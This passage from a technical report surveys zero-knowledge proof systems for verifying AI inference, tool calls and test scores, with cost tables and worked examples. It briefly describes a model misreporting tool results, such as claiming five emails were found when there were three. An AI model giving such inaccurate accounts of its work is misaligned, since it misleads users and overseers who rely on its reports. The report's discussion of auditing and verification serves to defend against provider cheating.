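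*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as the first to prove all the tokens of a reply efficiently. A simple prover would make a new proof for each token and process the growing text again every time. DeepProve runs after the reply is finished and proves for all the tokens at once that each follows from the ones before it. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. Xia and colleagues repeated one of the tests and reached 57 tokens per minute, compared with the 64 the developers had reported, so the published speeds seem sound.

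Attestable, an Israeli company founded by three mathematicians in 2025, announced much higher speeds in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives the company's figure as 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU. Attestable labels this an alpha result. The company says its proofs keep both the model and the customer's data confidential, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.

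The table sets these systems beside FlashProve and Solberg's Sable:

| System | Model (weights) | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2 (13 billion) | one A100 GPU | 2,048 | 803 s | under 200 kB | seconds at most | yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million), Gemma 3 (270 million) | CPU servers | 64 to 1,024 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s | yes, according to its developers |
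| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | one H100 GPU | 16,000 | about 5 minutes | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.2–0.6 s | yes, according to the company |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, 16 billion used per token) | one H100 GPU | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 19 MB per request | 17 s | yes |

Attestable has published a speed but no proving time, so the five-minute figure is calculated from that speed. DeepProve's token counts and proof sizes come from Xia and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3.

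The rows are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things, run on different machines, and use different number formats and security levels. zkLLM covers one pass over a prompt, FlashProve's default proof covers a single output token, and DeepProve and Sable cover a whole reply. In the refactored public version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues ran, someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass, so that code does not yet tie a proof to one model.

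Solberg compares the systems more fairly by dividing proving time by the number of weights and tokens. zkLLM needs about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, and Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75. Some of this improvement comes from the newer GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores, and Sable does not have to hide anything. FlashProve hides the weights and needs about 0.56 picoseconds for each weight it uses, although it works with shorter texts, which are easier to prove. Secrecy therefore probably does not account for most of the proving time. The same division gives about 0.6 picoseconds for Attestable.

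Attestable and Sable have also both reported proving speeds for one text of 16,000 tokens (53 and 41 tokens per second, respectively) and for four texts of 4,000 tokens each (77 and 65). The speeds are close, but Attestable's proofs are at least 30 times smaller and take less than a second to check, which is a considerable advance if the security claims hold up. Sable's code is public, but noze points out that by 12 August Attestable had not named its proof system, published a security analysis or given outsiders anything they could run.

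### How sumcheck shortens a long sum

zkLLM, DeepProve and Sable all use sumcheck to prove matrix products. The Longfellow example applied it to the values of one formula, but here it has to check a sum of products taken from two committed lists.

Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the activations are 2, 1, 4 and 3. The prover claims that the sum of their products is 2 + 2 + 12 + 15 = 31. Two variables, a and b, each 0 or 1, identify a position in a list. The first, a, selects the first or second half of the list, and b selects the first or second number in that half.

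1. The prover draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second half. For the weights, the lines are 1 + 2a (from 1 to 3) and 2 + 3a (from 2 to 5). For the activations, they are 2 + 2a and 1 + 2a. The prover multiplies the matching lines, adds the two products and sends the result, 4 + 13a + 10a².
2. The verifier checks that a = 0 and a = 1 give 4 + 27 = 31. It then picks a random a, say 2, for which the formula gives 70.
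3. The prover puts a = 2 into its lines, which shortens the weights to 5 and 8 and the activations to 6 and 5. The products of these shorter lists should add up to 70. The prover draws lines again, 5 + 3b and 6 − b, and sends their product, 30 + 13b − 3b².
4. The verifier checks that b = 0 and b = 1 give 30 + 40 = 70. It picks a random b, say 3, and gets 42.
5. Each list has now shrunk to one number, 14 for the weights and 3 for the activations. The prover uses its commitments to show that these two numbers are correct, and the verifier checks that 14·3 = 42.

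A prover that falsely claimed 32 could send 5 + 12a + 10a² in the first step. This would pass the verifier's check, because the formula gives 5 at a = 0 and 27 at a = 1, which add up to 32. But if the verifier then picked a = 2, the formula would give 69 while the shortened lists give 70, so the prover would have to prove another false claim. The false formula matches the correct one only at a = 1, and Sable's verifier picks a from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so it is very unlikely to pick 1.

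Each round halves the lists, so the prover's total work is about equal to two passes over the full lists. The verifier does only a few operations per round.

To cover a whole model, the prover starts at the output and works backwards. The sumcheck for one layer ends with a claim about that layer's inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the next sumcheck starts from that claim. The chain ends at the first layer, whose inputs come from the tokens.

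### Where the time goes

Even with sumcheck, proving remains much slower than computing. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on one layer of a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights, using 2,048 tokens, proving the layer took 249 times as long as computing it on the same GPU.

Much of the gap comes from finite-field arithmetic, the exact arithmetic with remainders that proofs require. AI chips get their speed from special units that multiply low-precision numbers, and most provers don't use these units. zkLLM's remainders are about 256 bits long, so each fills eight 32-bit words. The usual method of multiplying two of them takes 64 smaller multiplications, and then the prover has to find the remainder. Sable's 31-bit numbers each fit in one word.

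The prover also has to record every intermediate value, whereas an ordinary service can discard most of them as soon as the next layer has used them. Sable commits to about 83 billion of these values for a text of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 20 million per token. For 16,384 tokens, the record grows to about 600 billion values, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. It grows faster than the text because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. In zkLLM, producing the record took 32% of the proving time for 1,024 tokens and 44% for 2,048.

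Commitments add more work, since the prover has to process every recorded number to produce the fingerprints and later open them. Xia and colleagues measured this in VeriLoRA, which proves steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). For a model with 7 billion weights, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time to open the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6 seconds to 55. A provider can spread the fixed part of this work over several requests by proving them together. Sable, for example, needs 2.7 times as long for four texts as for one.

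Memory mostly affects whether a machine can produce a proof, rather than how long the proof takes. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, moving data took at most 8% of the proving time. But proving the fine-tuning of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, while an 80-gigabyte GPU finished the proof in 327 seconds. DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. It could not run a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration tested.

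The slowest step varies between provers. Sumcheck took 80 to 85% of the time in one system, while in others the largest share went to table lookups, commitments or the record of intermediate values. This makes quick improvements hard to find. A GPU method called Chimera made sumcheck almost eight times faster, but the whole proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes slowed the prover down. Large speedups will probably require designing the model's number format and the proof system together, as Solberg did with Sable.

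### Sable: a whole reply, bit for bit

Sable proves that an integer version of the model produced exactly the given reply to the given prompt, including any random draws. Solberg tested it with Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, at a rental price of $2.50 an hour:

| Texts in one proof | Proving time | Compared with serving | Cost per text | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 times | 6.4 cents | 135 MiB |
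| four of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 45 times | 4.4 cents | 239 MiB |
| one of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 times | 28 cents | 346 MiB |

These ratios depend on the serving setup used as the baseline. Solberg compared the proofs with Sable's own program for running the integer model. SGLang, a widely used serving program, runs an ordinary 8-bit version of Qwen faster, and the ratio for one short text is about 90 when SGLang is the baseline. The model wrote only 16 tokens of each text, and the rest was prompt. As with FlashProve, the ratio would be lower for a service that writes long replies one at a time.

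The full record for a long text does not fit in the machine's memory, so Sable handles one layer at a time. It goes through the model once to commit to the values, then works back from the output to prove them, recomputing each layer's values instead of storing them. Even so, a text of 16,384 tokens uses 72 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes, and one of 32,768 does not fit.

A mixture-of-experts model is not necessarily much easier to prove. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its 30 billion weights for each token, yet Sable still takes 85 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens. The comparisons between tokens and the commitment to all the weights do not shrink when the model uses fewer experts.

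Sable's main drawbacks are that its proofs are large and not zero-knowledge. More than half of a 135-MiB proof consists of values that the prover opens at random positions, including the unmasked values that make Sable unsuitable for secret weights. A proof for several texts also exposes data from all of them to the verifier, so a provider should not combine requests from different customers unless the verifier is an auditor with access to all of them.

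Solberg plans to fix both problems with a second proof showing that Sable's verifier had accepted the first. The customer would receive only the second proof, which would be short and zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that the first stage of this would add about 10% to the proving time, but most of it has not been built yet.

### What exactness costs in accuracy

A provider that wants its replies to match Sable's proofs has to serve the integer model. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and two common 8-bit versions. The comparison used MMLU, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

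| Version | Perplexity above the original | Same top token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

A loss of 1.4 points on MMLU is small, but the usual 8-bit versions lose almost nothing. A model can also change how it answers in ways that test scores don't show. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while Sable's version began 527 that way. The score fell by 1.7 points, mostly because answers in this style were wrong more often.

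About a third of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5 comes from rounding the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Using 12 bits for them instead of 8 would remove this part of the gap, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer for 4,096 tokens and 68% longer for 16,384. Better calibration adds no work to the proof. On the two Qwen3 models, dividing precision differently between queries and keys raised MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points, which the results in the previous paragraph already include.

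Exactness also slows down the service itself. With 32 requests at a time, each with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, the integer model produced 213 reply tokens per second. The 8-bit floating-point version produced 366 in SGLang. A provider that switched to the integer model would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs to produce replies at the same rate, even without generating any proofs, although better software could narrow the gap.

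### Proving every reply, or one in a thousand

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, each as long as Solberg's test of 4,096 tokens. Serving one takes 1.86 seconds on one GPU, and proving it takes 92.5 seconds. If the GPUs are busy around the clock, the daily figures are:

| | GPUs | Cost per day | Proofs to store or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the integer model | 22 | $1,300 | none |
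| Extra to prove every reply | 1,071 | $64,000 | 141 terabytes |
| Extra to prove one reply in 1,000 | about 1 | $64 | 141 gigabytes |

Proving a random sample of replies adds about 5% to the hardware, or one GPU. Switching to the integer model would add about nine GPUs to the roughly 12 that the 8-bit floating-point version would need for the same requests.

A random sample protects customers only if the provider cannot tell in advance which replies it will have to prove. Xia and colleagues call the general approach "commit first, prove later". For a chat service it could work like this:

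1. The provider puts a hash of every request and reply into a Merkle tree and publishes the root at the end of the day. Each customer can check that the tree contains the reply they actually received.
2. After that, a random draw that the provider cannot influence selects one reply in every thousand.
3. The provider proves the selected replies. A missing proof counts as a failure.

An exact integer model keeps the stored record small because the provider can recompute everything else from the weights, the tokens and any random seed. A fine-tuning system described by Xia and colleagues instead stores intermediate values for later checks, which takes 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

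If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, the chance of catching a provider that sends k false replies is 1 − 0.999ᵏ:

| False replies | Chance that the audit selects at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A provider that used a cheaper model for 1% of its million daily requests would send 10,000 false replies a day and almost certainly fail the audit on the first day. The total number of requests does not affect the chance of detection, so 3,000 false replies are as likely to be found among a billion requests as among a million.

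The audit gives much weaker protection to an individual customer. An attacker who tampered with one important reply would escape detection 999 times out of 1,000. The provider could therefore also offer to prove any reply a customer asks about later. At 6.4 cents per proof, customers could afford this for the replies that matter most, such as one that approved a large payment. Song applies random selection inside each reply, so every reply is partly checked.

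Penalties can make up for a low audit rate when a provider cheats to save money. Serving a request costs about 0.13 cents, so a provider cannot save more than that by cheating on it. With one reply in 1,000 audited, any penalty above $1.30 per failed proof would cost the provider more on average than it saved. Someone who tampers with a reply to steal from a customer could gain far more than the cost of serving it, so a penalty of that size would not deter them.

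A failed audit counts as evidence of cheating only if honest providers almost never fail. Providers therefore have to serve the integer model, not just use it for proofs. An honest provider could still fail if a number grew too large and the prover had to stop. Solberg found no cases of this in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble.

Privacy limits who can audit, because Sable's verifier needs the full prompt and reply, which would expose customers' conversations to an outside auditor. Customers can check their own proofs instead, which takes a 135-MiB download and about 19 seconds on one processor core.

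A provider that hides its weights can also cheat, even if it proves every reply. The *Hollow-LLM Attack* by Gong, Liu and Li, which Xia and colleagues cite, describes weights that have the size and architecture of a large model but compute only what a much smaller one does. The provider can commit to these weights, run the small model to save computation, and still produce valid proofs. Customers of an open model such as Qwen2.5 can prevent this by recomputing the commitment.

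## Proving a whole AI service: hidden prompts, sampling and tool calls

A commercial AI service's reply depends on more than the model's weights. The provider usually puts a hidden system prompt before the user's question, and the model may write hundreds of tokens of hidden reasoning before the first visible word. The provider also chooses the rule for randomly sampling each token, the number format used in the computation, and whether the model can call tools such as web search. It can save money or steer the answer by changing any of these while still using the promised weights.

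Two designs from 2026 try to cover these parts of an AI service. FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, deals with prompts, reasoning, sampling and number formats. Despite its name, it is not from Anthropic. zkAgent, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, adds the tools that a provider runs.

### Why one model gives different replies

AI services can give different replies to the same question even under greedy decoding, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025) quotes its main finding, that the number of requests a GPU processes together varies with the load on the server. That number can change the order in which the GPU adds up long sums, and therefore the rounding. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

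FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer model, so an honest provider that serves the floating-point original may be unable to prove its reply. Solberg avoids this by serving the integer model. Song wants providers to keep their existing software, so FlashProve-Next has to accept every result that an honest provider's floating-point arithmetic could have produced.

### Committing to prompts and random draws

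Before the service opens, the provider publishes a commitment that identifies its whole configuration, including the weights in the format the provider uses, the hidden prompts, the rule and secret key for random sampling, and the rule for ending a reply. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed. Making this proof took about an hour for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

Each reply's proof shows that the model used the committed prompt, so a customer knows that the provider has not changed the prompt since publishing the identifier. A provider that rewrites the prompt, perhaps to make the model reason less, has to publish a new identifier, although it can reuse the commitment to the weights. The proof doesn't reveal what the prompt says, so it would still verify if the prompt told the model to recommend the provider's own products.

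Hidden reasoning counts as part of the reply. A provider that used a cheap model for the reasoning and the promised model for the short answer would normally fail, because most of the generated tokens would come from the wrong model.

Random sampling needs more care, because a provider that could choose the random numbers could largely choose the reply. In FlashProve-Next, they come from a fixed function of the committed key and fresh numbers from the customer and the server. Suppose the model gives three tokens the weights 50, 30 and 20, and the function produces a number from 0 to 99. A number below 50 selects the first token, 50 to 79 the second, and 80 or more the third. If the function gives 62, the service has to send the second token. (Song's actual rule first picks a group of 32 tokens and then one token from the group, which takes less computation to prove.)

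Rounding makes these boundaries uncertain. If the first weight could be anything from 49 to 51, the number 50 could fall on either side of the boundary, so the proof has to accept either of the first two tokens, and the provider can choose between them. Song keeps such cases rare by requiring 32-bit scores, which by Song's estimates make the uncertain band at least 30 times narrower than 16-bit scores would.

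### Checking one piece at a time

During a reply, the serving software runs as usual while an add-on records the inputs and outputs of every large operation, such as a matrix product. The proof comes afterwards:

1. The provider commits to the whole record, together with the request and the visible reply.
2. A hash of all this selects pieces of the computation at random, favouring those that take more work.
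3. For each piece, the prover computes a reference result from the recorded input and the committed weights, and shows that the recorded output is close enough to it.

The third step takes place inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the customer sees neither the numbers nor which pieces the hash selected.

The earlier example of adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 with three significant digits shows how to define "close enough". Just above 1,000, the numbers that three digits can represent are 10 apart, so each addition can introduce a rounding error of at most 5, and two additions can be off by at most 10. The exact sum is 1,008, so both 1,000 and 1,010 would pass, but 940, which a different set of weights might give, would fail. The next piece starts from whichever number the service recorded, so the allowed errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

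Song's tolerance depends on the size of the numbers that go into a sum, which can be much larger than the result. A fixed percentage of the result would not work, because an honestly computed result can be off by 100%. In the same arithmetic, 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0, although the right answer is 4.

Honest replies also have to pass every time, because missing proofs leak information about the model. Song calculates that an attacker who sent about a million requests could exploit a failure rate of one in a million. In tests on about 2.2 million pieces of honest computation from six models, none fell outside the tolerance.

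That result required higher precision than the default in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, which lets some long sums use 16-bit partial results. With this default, three quarters of the results Song checked from the affected operations in one model exceeded the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. Using 32-bit partial sums and scores instead slowed the service by 1.2 to 2.7%.

### How many checks are enough

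If half of the computation is wrong, k randomly chosen pieces will all be correct with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Ten random checks would therefore miss the fraud about one time in a thousand.

As with other proofs that use the Fiat-Shamir transform, a cheat can change the random values in its commitment and try again in private. With 105 checks, the chance that any of the 2⁶⁴ attempts Song allows for succeeds is at most

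2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

Song's target is 2⁻⁴⁰, so this uses half of the permitted risk and leaves the rest for other failures, such as a hash collision.

FlashProve-Next makes 105 checks in each of three pools: the computation on the input, the computation on the generated text, and the random choice of tokens. A single pool would give little protection to short replies with long prompts. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply 500, the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation. A provider that generated the whole reply with a model that needs less compute would pass 105 checks from a single pool with probability 0.95¹⁰⁵, or about 0.5%, and could expect to succeed after a few hundred private attempts.

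A customer or auditor can instead supply the random seed after the provider has committed to its record. Song then assumes far fewer attempts (2³⁰) and accepts a higher total risk (2⁻²⁰), so 51 checks per pool are enough.

At the default setting, FlashProve-Next's guarantee covers only deviations that affect at least half of the computation or at least half of the generated tokens. Its 105 random checks would very probably also catch a deviation of just under half, but they often miss small ones. Changing one token can reverse the meaning of an answer, and if a provider changed one token in a 300-token reply, the checks would all miss it about 70% of the time.

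A provider can publish a lower threshold, but proofs then take longer:

| Deviation covered by the guarantee | Checks per pool | Checks in total | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 | 315 | 1× |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 | about 1.95× |
| 20% or more | 327 | 981 | about 3.1× |
| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 | about 6.6× |

Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money affect most of the computation. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, swapping in a different small model put 82% of the computation out of tolerance, and reducing the weights to four bits put 68% out of tolerance. When Song also counted pieces that depended on a faulty one, both figures rose to 100%. This argument covers common kinds of cheating, but Song excludes some tricks designed around the checks, and with very long texts a provider could skip some work without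 leaving the rounding tolerance.

### What Song has run

Song has proved complete replies from two small models:

| Model | Checks | GPU | Total proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 65 minutes | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | RTX 6000D | 9.5 minutes | 8 MiB | 11 s |
| Qwen3-4B (4 billion weights) | 6 | RTX 6000D | 4.6 minutes | 8 MiB | 7 s |

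The first run covered the two parts the design is meant to hide, an 11-token system prompt and 116 tokens of reasoning, along with a 15-token question and a 10-token answer. Producing the text took less than four seconds, and proving it took about 1,000 times as long. The newer version, tested on a reply without hidden reasoning, reduced this to about 103 times, partly by using a faster GPU and fewer checks.

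Checking random pieces has therefore not yet brought the overhead of proofs down to a low level. Song's ratio of 103 is higher than FlashProve's 72, even though its baseline is a GPU serving one request at a time, which is inefficient and so lowers the ratio. Song currently relies on proving only about 1% of replies to limit the total overhead. Recording every reply, proved or not, slowed the service by 53 to 85% in the first version and by 1 to 13% in a later test on the 4-billion-weight model.

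The run on Qwen3-4B shows that the software can handle a larger model, but it offers no real security. With only two checks per pool, a provider that got half of a pool wrong would pass one time in four. For a 30-billion-weight model, Song proved only a selection of matrix products. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it revealed the weights involved and did not link the proven products to the reply that the service sent.

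In a separate test with 12 checks, the verifier accepted an honest reply from Qwen3-0.6B and rejected all 13 altered cases, which included coarser weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. However, the newer version needs about 100 gigabytes of main memory even for this small model, and its security analysis is incomplete. Lean proofs cover large parts of the protocol but do not yet connect the theorems to the code that builds the proofs. The design also excludes requests where the customer sets how random the sampling is, an option many services offer.

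### Tool calls in zkAgent

In an AI agent, the model writes a request for a tool, a program runs the tool, and the result joins the text that the model reads next. A provider that runs the tool can invent the result. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight to Oslo, and the provider replaces the search results with its partners' fares. The model then computes its recommendation correctly from false data. FlashProve-Next locks the tool's result into the record before the model continues, but it does not check where the result came from.

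*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the whole transcript of such a task. The proof shows that the model produced each of its steps from the text before it, and that every tool result came from an authenticated run of the tool. The claim about tool results relies on two kinds of additional proof.

zkTLS suits data from websites. On an ordinary encrypted connection, both ends hold the same secret keys, so a provider could write a fake page afterwards and encrypt it as if the site had sent it. Some zkTLS methods prevent this by having a third party hold part of the keys until the provider has committed to the data it received. The customer then has to trust that the third party and the provider are not colluding. A zkVM proves that a given program produced a given output from a given input, so it suits tools that are programs themselves, such as a calculator.

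Like DeepProve, zkAgent proves all the tokens of a finished text together. For a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, proving takes 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and checking takes 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that proving is 767 times faster than with zkGPT, which would also need 4,361 seconds for checking. Much of the difference arises because zkGPT makes a separate proof for each token, and each proof takes about 8.5 seconds to check. In a second test, on a real task for a coding assistant, zkAgent took 99.74 seconds for proving and 0.28 seconds for checking.

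GPT-2 is far too small to be a useful agent, so its proving time per token is a poor guide to how long proving a modern agent would take. zkAgent also uses a quantised model. zkAgent's number format ensures that an honest prover can finish a proof for any input, but a provider that served the original floating-point model would face the same mismatch as with FlashProve.

### Whether the tool's answer is true

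With zkTLS, a provider can prove that a fare came from an airline's website, but the website may be wrong or out of date. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not ensure that tool results are true, and zkAgent's additional proofs show only where a result came from.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, describes a related problem called the source-integrity gap, in which a proof is valid even though the agent committed to a false number. In the paper's system, one agent can prove to another that a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. A proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to check, but it covers only the number the first agent committed to. If the order was for €40,000 and the limit is €10,000, an agent that committed to €400 could make a valid proof. Gopalakrishna prefers to fix this by making the proof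 next to the database that holds the order and having the database sign the commitment. That stops the agent from substituting a number, but the proof would still be valid if a clerk had typed the wrong amount into the database.

The model can also misreport a correct result, for example by writing that an email search returned five messages when it returned three. Basu (2026) points out in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that the proof will pass even if the model correctly computes a hallucination, a confident statement with no basis in fact.

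Basu instead proposes a signed receipt for each tool call, which software compares with the reply. On a test set of 1,800 agent replies, two thirds of them with planted errors, this method caught 87.6% of wrong counts and 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened. It added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. Receipts therefore take much less computation than proofs, and they catch errors that proofs miss. But whoever runs the tools also signs the receipts, and Song objects that a provider's receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. Receipts are more useful when the tools run on the customer's own computer.

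## Proving test scores and training of a hidden model

Knowing which model wrote a reply helps customers only if they know something about that model. Developers publish scores on tests of knowledge, bias and safety, but outsiders cannot rerun a test on weights they do not have. Researchers have therefore extended zero-knowledge proofs from single replies to properties of a model, such as its test scores or how its developer trained it.

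### The first proofs of test scores

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes the basic method. The developer runs the model on a public test set and makes a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so a reader can check that one model gave all the answers and then add up the score. A customer who later doubts a reply can ask for a proof of it with the same hash, which shows that the reply came from the model that earned the published score.

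If a developer publishes all of its model's answers, a competitor could use them to train a copy. Outsiders can also use them to look for problems the developer did not report, such as a face recognition system that works better on white men than on other people. The developer can prove only the total score, which prevents both the copying and the outside checks.

The software accepts almost any kind of neural network, but it is slow. A proof took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 weights. For a language model with 250,000 weights, proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. At that speed, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take one machine 32 days.

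Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended the method to training data. With their system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to a dataset and to the final weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced those weights. Other people can then propose questions about the data or the model, and the developer publishes each answer with a proof that it is correct. The developer can still refuse a question, for instance one that would reveal the training data itself. The estimated costs were modest:

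| Question | What the audit examined | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a film recommender push a certain film down its ranking? | 600 samples, for an answer within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same question | 14,979 samples, for an answer within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Does the training set contain pictures similar to a copyright holder's? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | two complete training runs | $8,456 |

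These models were tiny by current standards. The image classifier had about 3.5 million weights, and proving one training step on one picture took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. ZKAudit also cannot detect poisoned data. A developer who adds doctored examples to the dataset before committing to it can still correctly prove that the model was trained on that dataset.

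### Fairness proofs and hidden judges

Later systems handle larger models. *FairZK* (2025) computes a measure of fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, so the developer does not have to prove a separate run of the model for each person in a dataset. A proof for a model with 47 million weights took 343 seconds. The developer cannot improve the result by choosing a favorable dataset, but the result is only meaningful if the summary describes the people the model will be used on.

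Tests of open-ended replies also need a judge. Many developers use a reward model, which scores a reply to a prompt. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) proved scores from hidden reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Producing a score with its proof took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. The versions of the reward models used in the proofs ranked pairs of replies in the same order as the originals in 93.5 to 99% of cases.

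The VRMaaS paper also tests proofs that cover only the calculation. Someone could change the surrounding details in six ways, such as attaching the score to another request, and the proof would remain valid. The statement that VRMaaS proves therefore includes the request, the model and the configuration. The paper does not claim that the judge is well trained or unbiased, so a score with a valid proof can still be unreliable.

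Slow proofs are less of a problem for tests than for chat, because a developer has to prove a score only once for each version of a model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits and methods that need less computation for heavy traffic. Commercial use still seems some way off. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs of their models' outputs as a product.

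### zkLLMPoT: a test the auditor chooses

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a test for hidden language models of more useful sizes. It goes as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and returns the result with a proof.
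5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the result is in the acceptable range.

The standard measure is the loss, which shows how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If a model gave the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. The auditor can also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or measure how strongly the model favours refusing a set of harmful requests. An unusually low loss on a private document suggests that the developer trained on it.

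The choice of test texts matters. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical papers cut the loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical texts would receive a valid proof of the improvement but would not learn that the model had become worse on the original kind.

The proof covers a forward pass, which is one run of the model over a text. This includes the multiplications by the weights, the comparisons between tokens, the nonlinear functions and the final scores. On one A100 GPU, with texts of 512 tokens, the costs were:

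| Model | Committing to the weights (once) | Proving one test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.1 billion weights | 138 s | 53 s |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41 s |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 175 s | 59 s |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42 s |
| Largest size, 13 billion | about half an hour | 131 s |

Checking takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the four smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes.

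These proving times are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation separately, on made-up data with the dimensions of real models, and added up the results. For some operations, they estimated the time from the trend at other sizes. They do not report the time for one complete proof about a trained model, which may well be longer.

The proof does not cover any training, although its name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training". This keeps the required computation low, because it does not depend on how long the developer trained the model. But a developer could also pass with a stolen model, or with one trained on data it had promised not to use.

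### Why the auditor chooses the prompts last

If the developer knew the test prompts before committing to a model, it could train the model on the correct answers. The model would get a perfect score, and the proof would be valid because the committed model did answer every question correctly, but the score would show nothing about other questions. The developer should therefore learn the prompts only after committing, when it can no longer change any weight to prepare for them without changing the fingerprint.

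The prompts also have to be hard to guess. If an auditor always draws from the same public list of 10,000 questions, a developer can train on the whole list in advance. The main weakness of proofs on public test sets is that the questions may already have been in the training data. An auditor can keep a private collection instead, but zkLLMPoT reveals the chosen texts to the developer during the test, so the auditor needs new ones to test the next version of the model.

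If a hash of the commitment selects the prompts, as in the Fiat-Shamir transform, no auditor is needed. But the developer can then retry in private, changing only the random numbers in its hiding commitment until the hash selects easy prompts. Having a live auditor or a public random draw select the prompts after the commitment prevents this.

### What 3,000 prompts without a failure show

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random and the committed model handles all of them acceptably. As in the random audit of replies, a model that fails on a fraction p of such prompts shows no failure in n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this gives

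0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

A model that fails on at least one prompt in a thousand would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians would say the failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

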